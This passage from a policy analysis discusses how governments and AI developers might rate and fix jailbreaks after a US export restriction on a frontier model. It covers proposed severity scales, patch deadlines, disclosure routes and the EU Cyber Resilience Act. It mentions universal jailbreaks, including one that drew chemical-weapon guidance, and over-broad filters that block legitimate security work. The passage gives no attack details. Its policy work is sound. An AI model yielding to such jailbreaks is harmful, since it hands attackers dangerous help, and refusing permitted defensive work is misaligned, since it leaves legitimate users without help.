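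The administration maintained that the bypass Amazon found unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, but there is little public evidence for this, and the published record favors Anthropic on how severe the finding was. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

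### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

The record is more favorable to the administration here. Anthropic did not take the models down until the letter arrived, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In its statement that evening, Anthropic argued against the recall and did not mention a patch. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated, had moved to fix it or pause access.

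The two sides also disagree about how long Anthropic had to respond. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while the company's source described a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The letter came more than four hours after that call, so the conversation went on well past the deadline. Anthropic can fairly complain that the government gave it short notice, but the company had already heard about the jailbreak from Amazon.

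Ninety minutes is enough time to switch a model off but not to train and test a new classifier, so by Friday afternoon the choice between fixing and withdrawing was in effect a demand to withdraw. That demand would be reasonable if attackers were about to cause serious harm, but not if the bypass revealed only what weaker models could already do. The government had no published way to tell these situations apart.

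Officials may also have had reasons other than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the government had known of the June 9 release in advance and had not objected. The agencies trusted Anthropic less after it widened access to an earlier Mythos model, including to a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Other developers therefore can't infer from this case alone how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in.

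### What "fixed" meant

Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because an attacker who is blocked can keep trying.

The 99% figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no success rate for variants of it, although earlier research had found that blocking one version of an attack can leave related versions working. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so by this account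 the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose reported failure had led it to restrict the model. Their reported opinion includes no threshold that the old version failed and the new one passed.

Anthropic said that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted a similar problem, telling the Washington Examiner that nobody could stop the technique without making the model worse at finding bugs and testing repairs. At launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* had already judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. The new classifier may therefore have hurt defenders more than attackers, who could get the same help from weaker models.

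Anthropic also made promises about the future. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter in which Lutnick listed three:

- Anthropic will look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked.
- It will work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It will report malicious activity to the government.

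Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. A new jailbreak could presumably count as changed circumstances, so Anthropic has no assurance that the next one won't bring the controls back.

Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that advance national-security capabilities, it will give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards. When it learns of a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify officials and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. None of the published commitments sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or a deadline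 for fixing them.

In the post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick explained lifting the controls by citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, and he did not mention a success rate either. In export control, diversion means that a controlled item ends up with someone who isn't supposed to have it. In practice, "fixed" meant that Anthropic had blocked one technique, promised to cooperate, and satisfied officials about the diversion risk, though they had not made public what level of risk was acceptable. An outsider can in principle check whether the technique is blocked, but another developer could not tell from the decision what it had to achieve.

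### Why nobody could have stopped every jailbreak

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had asked for much more during the talks, namely guardrails that nobody could bypass. Security experts told them that every current AI model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix.

Even a developer who managed to build such guardrails could not have proved it by testing. The demand would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely, but the government dropped it in practice by accepting a classifier aimed at a single technique.

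Anthropic argued on June 12 that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. That follows if a jailbreak alone was grounds for recall, since AISI had also jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, though that model was not recalled. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not considered national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. The grounds for recall therefore seem to have been a jailbreak combined with a certain level of capability, which would exempt most models at first but cover more as the industry advances. Before the end of June, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan.

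### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on this kind of model. The order, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

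The scheme is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing new AI models. The Commerce Department nevertheless required a license for Fable 5 within two weeks. This did not formally contradict the order, because Lutnick relied on export-control law and section 3(c) limits only the powers the order creates. Still, a developer who read the order on June 9 would have had little reason to expect what happened on June 12.

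Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress did not design the powers it relied on for publicly available AI systems that people use over the internet, and that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied, and the government withdrew the controls before any court had to decide whether the directive was lawful.

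The order provides for measuring what a model can do but does not specify how well its safeguards must resist attack. It also includes no procedure for a model already on the market.

### The White House framework of August

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary scheme. The White House said on August 3 that it had met the deadline, but it did not publish the result. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the capability threshold is classified under the order, but the framework is not. A White House official said that officials would not necessarily broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

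Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed at a White House meeting on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models (those whose developers don't release the underlying files) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies conduct the 30-day review and want to see models that are nearly ready for release. Open models are exempt, and the framework states that it should not be read as restricting them after release. This exemption leaves an awkward gap for jailbreaks, because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

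A review before release, like a certification test, cannot cover techniques that people invent later. The reported terms include no trigger for a second review and no standard for withdrawing a model that passed the first.

Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats two developers with similar jailbreaks alike, because it hasn't published its criteria. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the rulebook under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP.

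### The bills in Congress

Two House bills, both announced on July 23, would give the government explicit power over models already in use. One, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model after a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026).

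The bill also provides for certifying developers' practices, rather than a model's success rate against jailbreaks. According to Policy Gradients, large developers would need certification that they comply with a safety framework of their choice. Outside evaluators would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices were adequate. A new jailbreak would invalidate such a certificate only if it revealed that the developer had not followed its framework or that its practices were inadequate.

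Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Developers would have to report incidents and build the technical means to slow or shut down their models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

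In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had itself called for governments to have the legal power to block dangerous models. Anthropic proposed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" as the test for blocking a model, and fines tied to a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

| Rule or proposal | Who decides | Test for blocking a released model |
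|---|---|---|
| Directive of June 12 | Commerce Department | None stated |
| Executive order of June 2 | NSA director, on which models are covered | None |
| White House framework | Officials from several agencies | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, found in writing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Could cause catastrophic harm |
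| Anthropic's proposal | Government | Significant risk of catastrophic harm |

Both bills and Anthropic's proposal base their tests on how much harm a model might do, so a jailbreak would matter only if it made a catastrophe more likely. Amazon's finding, as publicly described, would probably not have met the FRONTIER Act's test, because weaker models on the market could already do the same. "Could cause catastrophic harm" is a looser test. An official might argue that a model with Mythos-level hacking ability meets it whenever anyone finds a hole in the safeguards, and Fable 5 might then still have gone offline.

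The stricter test might not have prevented the shutdown either. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Such an order would last about 45 days, according to PolicyRisk. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so the department could have kept it off the market for that whole period before making a final finding. But it would have had to identify a catastrophic risk, which Lutnick's letter did not do, and the bill requires courts to hear such cases quickly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

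## Rating a jailbreak's severity and setting a deadline for the fix

A law that requires developers to keep fixing jailbreaks after approval needs a severity threshold, because AISI has found jailbreaks in every frontier system it tested, as Davies reported. If every jailbreak put a developer in violation until the developer issued a fix, all developers would always be in violation, and the regulator could choose which ones to punish.

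A success rate alone is a poor threshold because it doesn't measure what the attacker obtains. A jailbreak that works every time but yields only tutorial-level hacking advice matters less than one that works once in fifty tries and yields an attack on an unpatched flaw. The threshold has to reflect severity, and in 2026 Anthropic, CNAS and an industry body each proposed a way to rate it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

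In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the scale it was developing with other companies. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

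Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks or targets it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
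| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on hacking expertise, so a jailbreak scores low if the model's output is unreliable and the attacker needs an expert to pick out the parts that work. The third axis, ease of weaponization, depends instead on skill at prompting language models.

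Raters add the four scores, and the total determines the level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, which makes the scale roughly logarithmic. Adding scores on such a scale is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, since log a + log b = log(a × b). This suits jailbreaks fairly well, because the danger grows with the product of how much help each attacker gets and how many attackers can get it.

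Adding up the scores alone could overrate a harmless jailbreak. A public, effortless prompt that unlocked only textbook material would still score points on the three axes other than capability gain. Anthropic therefore added a rule that any jailbreak with zero capability gain rates CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a standard attack on a website's database, of the kind found in common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

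The total is a minimum. Raters may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The model has produced something dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to stop the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

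The first reason is needed because the formula gives a technique that works on only one vulnerability a breadth score of zero, even if that vulnerability exists in millions of computers.

The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from arguing down a high total afterwards, but not from scoring the axes too low to begin with. Capability gain is the most tempting axis to score too low, because a zero there makes the overall rating CJS-0. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done, so the jailbreak behind the June shutdown would presumably rate CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale in the weeks after that dispute, so this rating would not be independent support for Anthropic's side.

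### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that runs inside a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic rates three hypothetical cases, and in each, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. Two of the cases are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it, so the capability gain and the severity are both high. The third case involves a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

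Rating a jailbreak by the capability it adds beyond what is already available is a sensible way to describe risk, since nobody needs to jailbreak an AI model for something a free scanner provides, but it causes problems when a legal duty depends on the rating. Suppose a developer has 30 days to fix any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above, and on day 20 another company releases a model that offers the same capability to everyone. If the regulator rates the jailbreak on day 30, the capability gain is zero and the developer has no duty to fix it, even though its model was the only source of that help for 20 days. A developer that expects competitors to catch up therefore has a reason to delay the fix.

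The duty would also depend on other companies' safeguards. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among an attacker's existing tools. If raters also counted rival models with their safeguards broken, the worst-defended model on the market would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in all the others. This is a practical concern, because FAR.AI had broken two of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* for less than $300 each. By contrast, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide of a bounty program for AI flaws, treats a technique that works on ten models as more severe than one that works on a single model. A regulator could reconcile the two approaches by comparing the jailbreak with what attackers could do before anyone had found it. Otherwise, a technique that broke every model at once might appear to add nothing to what attackers could already do.

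Severity can also rise while the model stays the same. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. If someone posts it online, it gets the full score for discoverability, and the developer may now have to fix it urgently. That change is easier to defend because the danger really has grown.

The ban on lowering the level restricts the rater's discretion only within one assessment, so it doesn't solve the problem of the baseline falling before a later assessment, as in the Log4Shell example. A law could freeze the baseline on the day the developer learns of the jailbreak and base the deadline on the resulting rating. The developer might then have to keep blocking something that had become freely available, which would hinder defenders who use it. Letting the developer apply for a new rating, with the fix staying in place until the regulator decides,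 would resolve most of this problem.

Someone also has to establish the baseline, meaning what other models and tools could already do. In its Log4Shell example, Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. In a real case, the rater would have to run the same task on other models and tools, preferably within days. The developer should not be the only one to choose which models and tools are tested.

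### The proposals from CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them are close to Anthropic's. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the output is and, as with Anthropic's version, gives a lower rating if the capability is already available elsewhere. "Universality" measures how many requests the jailbreak works on, including requests in unrelated fields, so the proposal also suits biological and chemical misuse. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

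The fourth, "depth", has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for one question, those that keep working through a longer conversation, and those that let the model carry out a long task on its own. AISI's results on Fable 5 suggest this distinction is useful, since its testers needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions but days to extend it to tasks with several steps. Under Anthropic's scale, a rater would have to account for this difference under capability gain or breadth.

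The CNAS proposal has no points or formula, so two raters could describe a jailbreak identically and still disagree about its overall severity. Its advantage is that CAISI and the NSA would judge severity instead of the developer. CNAS wants them to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models before judging how severe it is. Those tests would also provide the comparison with other models that a moving baseline requires.

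The third proposal is a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks, put forward in November by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). These criteria resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes, which suggests that the large developers are converging on one approach. Members had already published safety frameworks in which a dangerous capability triggers extra safeguards, though the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for cyber risks are hard to set and evaluate.

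Neither Anthropic's text nor the CNAS proposal sets a response time for any severity level. CNAS recommends only that higher risk should bring a "stronger, swifter response". The Forum chose CVSS as its model, but CVSS scores don't come with deadlines. Organizations that used the scores, above all the US government, set the deadlines for fixing software flaws.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against repeating the mistake of prioritizing flaws by severity alone. It cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity worked no better than choosing at random, because attackers may never use a severe flaw. Security teams later added the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. The CJS scale has no equivalent. Its discoverability axis indicates how easily attackers could get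 a jailbreak, but none of its four axes records whether any of them are using it. The scale also leaves out where the model is deployed, although the same technique does far more damage against an AI agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot.

### Three days for US agencies

On June 10, 2026, two days before the government restricted Fable 5, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing software flaws. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that agencies must fix, disable or remove the most dangerous vulnerable software within three calendar days. They have up to two weeks for many other flaws and up to two months for the least serious. The earlier limit for flaws that attackers were known to be using was two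 weeks, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA BOD 26-04 Mandates 3-Day Patch Window for Federal Agencies*.

Before the directive, CISA gave every flaw known to be under attack the same deadline, according to the security company Tenable. It now rates urgency using four factors: how exposed the affected system is, whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage the attack does. Together they produce 16 tiers, as four yes-or-no questions would. For the worst flaws, the three-day deadline starts when CISA adds the flaw to its public catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. Agencies must also carry out forensic triage for these flaws, which means checking for signs that attackers have already got in.

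CISA attributed the shorter deadlines to the number of flaws AI is uncovering and how quickly attackers now exploit them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

The directive binds about 100 civilian agencies and departments. It excludes national security systems and systems that intelligence agencies run, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. Private companies don't have to follow it, though CISA strongly encourages them to. Rosanes expects insurers to use the three-day window as a standard when they assess a company's defenses.

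Agencies are also responsible for the cloud services they use, even those certified by FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud products. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) objects that this is unusually onerous and removes much of the reason to certify a service. But exempting certified services looks worse, because a certificate won't stop an attacker who has found a new way in. The directive keeps approval separate from the duty to fix vulnerabilities. Rules for certified AI models would need to do the same.

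It is less certain whether agencies can meet the new deadline. IANS Research calls the timelines unusually aggressive and shorter than those of most mature companies. Weekends and holidays count, so the fix for a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday is due on Monday. Assigning a flaw to a tier also requires data about it, and Resilient Cyber reports that this data remains incomplete. Before copying the three-day window, a regulator would want to know how often agencies meet it, and how often they do so by switching the software off.

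### What carries over to jailbreaks

Tiered deadlines would also suit jailbreaks well. The federal deadlines are two months, two weeks and three days, each less than a quarter as long as the one before, which fits a scale on which each level is several times worse than the last. A lawmaker could apply them to CJS-2, CJS-3 and CJS-4 and set no deadline for the lower levels.

However, raters may raise a jailbreak's level because the developer has no way to stop it soon. If the level also sets the deadline, the developer gets the least time for the repair that takes longest. The federal rule avoids this by letting an agency disable or remove software that it can't fix. A jailbreak rule could similarly require the developer to contain the danger within days and allow longer for the permanent repair. CNAS lists limiting access to users with a verified identity as a possible response, and a developer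 could apply that limit only to the affected type of request and keep the rest of the model online.

Evidence of real attacks should also help set the deadline for fixing a jailbreak, as it does for software vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also ties its fastest reporting deadlines to active exploitation. When an AI model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer's records contain much of this evidence, because attackers have to send their prompts to those servers. As a counterpart to forensic triage, the developer could search past conversations for the reported technique. The search would indicate how urgent the fix was, but the regulator would need a right to see the result, since a developer that finds no misuse would get more time.

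Other features transfer poorly to AI. An agency usually installs a patch that the software's maker has already written, whereas an AI developer has to create the fix, which may mean anything from retraining a classifier to redesigning it. A three-day deadline is therefore much harsher for the developer. But a fix to a model on the developer's own servers reaches every user at once, without thousands of organizations having to install it.

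Compliance is also harder to check for a jailbreak fix than for a software patch. An inspector can often tell from a version number whether an agency has installed a patch, but has to attack the model again to see whether variants of a jailbreak still work. The deadline therefore needs to come with an agreed retest.

Fixing a jailbreak quickly can also block legitimate work, because the quickest fix is a more cautious filter, and hacking requests often look the same whether they come from a criminal or a defender. Anthropic already blocks Fable 5 from penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate. It also blocks many requests for mostly defensive work, such as scanning public systems. Resilient Cyber's author set off the filters by asking Fable 5 for recent research about jailbreaks, and the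 older Opus 4.8 took over. A developer with three days left to fix a jailbreak would probably make the filter even broader.

The retest also has to cover harmless requests, because a fix can make the model refuse those too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. An overall index may not show that a fix has made the model refuse legitimate work from one group of users, such as people who test industrial control systems. To detect that, the regulator would need a set of harmless requests from the affected field, run before and after the fix. It could then let a developer overblock briefly during an emergency, provided refusals of harmless requests return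 to near their old level by the final deadline.

### How a finding reaches the developer

A deadline that starts when the developer learns of a jailbreak has no effect if the report never arrives. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Both run bounty programs that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. They also need permission to publish what they found, which Anthropic requires even after it has fixed the problem.

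Anthropic treats hacking jailbreaks more openly than weapons jailbreaks. Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak in Fable 5 through a HackerOne program, which doesn't pay but doesn't require a nondisclosure agreement either. Reporters can tell other affected developers about the jailbreak, and may publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less serious.

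Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google says this is because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. A law that set a deadline for fixes would have to specify whether an unread email of this kind starts the clock, because if it didn't, developers would have an incentive to leave reports unread.

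Software researchers who can't get an answer from a company can go to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports to the makers of affected products since 1988. It has handled jailbreaks at least once, and its report *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on services from most of the large AI companies. The center called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought they posed more risk because they worked on so many services. It didn't give them a severity score or set a deadline for fixing them.

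The dates in the notice show that a legal deadline counted from notification would have expired at different times for different companies, even though the jailbreak was the same. The center contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X, for Grok, on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave the first group 50 days' warning, Meta 38 and X 17. Attackers everywhere could read about the jailbreak as soon as it was published.

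The notice is also weak evidence that any company fixed the problem. It states that various companies had responded and changed their services, but the only company statement it records is DeepSeek's. DeepSeek called the report a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice lists the status of the six other companies as unknown. A year later, *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, reported a related failure at DeepSeek. A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so disclosure alone had evidently not been enough to get it fixed.

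### Who decides on severity and timing

Gleave's organization tests models for many of the leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others, so it has better access than most. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper complain that developers dispute how severe a finding is, decide on their own when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act. A developer that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. It may also worry about lawsuits, because a written record of a known jailbreak could help someone prove negligence.

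Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could inform governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

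Those changes would make the developer's grade easier to challenge, but the developer would still set the timetable. The two therefore also propose an independent clearinghouse, modeled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would receive reports all year, grade them on a common scale and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Publication would be delayed for a limited period, long enough for a reasonable fix. Simultaneous notice would remove the staggered start seen in the 2025 case, and the limit on secrecy would put some pressure on developers even without a legal penalty.

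Parts of this already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's process. Developers can still choose whether to respond to these reports.

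Resilient Cyber argues that the common scale will lack credibility if it is owned by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guides. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, with people from Anthropic, Google, NIST and the NSA among its founding members. Who maintains the scale matters even more when it sets a legal deadline, because whoever revises it can change which jailbreaks a developer has to fix.

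The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks in its models. Regulators could use those figures to set a deadline for each type of repair, instead of adopting the three-day deadline from a rule written for agencies that install other companies' patches.

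## The EU Cyber Resilience Act's duties to handle vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's main law on product cybersecurity, requires makers to keep fixing flaws after sale. Published as *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), it covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, such as baby monitors and operating systems. Legislators wrote it with conventional security flaws in mind, and it probably doesn't cover most jailbreaks. But it does deal with new attacks that appear after a product has passed, because it sets separate requirements for the product's state at sale and for the maker's work in the years afterwards.

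### What a maker owes at sale and afterwards

Part I of the Act's first annex covers the product itself, which the maker must put on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The product also needs secure default settings, protection against unauthorized access and a way to receive security updates. The maker uses a written risk assessment to determine which of these requirements apply.

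Part II is about the maker's processes. During the support period, the maker must:

- document the product's components and vulnerabilities
- remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks they pose
- test and review the product's security regularly
- send out security updates promptly and free of charge
- publish information about vulnerabilities once it has fixed them
- enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, which lets outsiders report a flaw and gives the maker time to fix it before the details become public.

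The support period lasts at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter.

Suppose an ordinary software product goes on sale in March, and in October a researcher finds a new way to attack it. The flaw existed in March, but nobody knew about it, so the product met the requirement at sale. The discovery doesn't put the maker in breach either, because a duty to handle vulnerabilities would make little sense if every vulnerability were already a breach. The maker breaches the Act if it leaves the flaw unfixed without good reason, has no proper channel for receiving the researcher's report, or hasn't been testing the product.

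A flaw discovered late can still reveal an earlier breach. Part I also requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and a flaw that any competent tester would have found suggests that the product never met that requirement. A maker that knows, or has reason to believe, that its product does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it.

Once the maker knows about the flaw, its later sales are also affected. Each unit must have all available security patches when the maker puts it on the market, so a router company can't keep shipping old stock with a flaw it already knows how to fix. The position on software downloads is less clear. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), guidance published in July 2026 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a version of a program as placed on the market only once, when the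 maker first supplies it. Later downloads only make it available. But the clause on known vulnerabilities uses the words "made available", which cover every commercial supply. On a strict reading, the maker would have to stop offering the download as soon as it learned of an exploitable flaw.

That reading would be harsh for developers who run an AI model as an online service. They supply the model anew every day, so a new jailbreak would put them in breach almost at once. A jailbreak rule based on the Act should therefore state that the requirement at sale applies on the release date and that only the handling duties apply afterwards.

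Orrick reports that, under the guidance, a maker can't meet the testing duty by simply repeating the same tests at intervals. It must also check regularly whether new threats call for new tests. For jailbreaks, this would prevent retests that use only older attacks.

### Deadlines for reporting, but none for the fix

The Act requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", but it sets no number of days for a patch, and what counts as delay depends on the risk. US agencies, by comparison, have three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws.

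The law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains how the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, interpret the duty to handle vulnerabilities. A maker doesn't have to fix every flaw immediately or in a fixed order. It weighs any real reason to wait against how severe the flaw is, how easily attackers could use it and how much harm they could do. Such reasons include fixing several flaws together in a slightly later release and avoiding an immediate fix that would needlessly take a critical system offline. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons to leave a known flaw open. ENISA wants the maker to record each decision and its reasoning, with a named owner and a review date.

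This flexibility would suit jailbreaks, since some repairs take far longer than others. But it also lets the maker set the timetable initially, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to AI developers doing this with jailbreaks. Under the Act, however, a regulator can demand the maker's internal documents and fine the maker if its reasons for waiting were poor.

The fixed deadlines are in Article 14 and apply to reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities. A vulnerability meets the Act's definition of "actively exploited" only if there is "reliable evidence" that an attacker has used it against someone's system without the owner's permission.

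| Report | Deadline | What starts the clock | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | The maker becomes aware of the exploited flaw | The countries where the product is on sale, if known |
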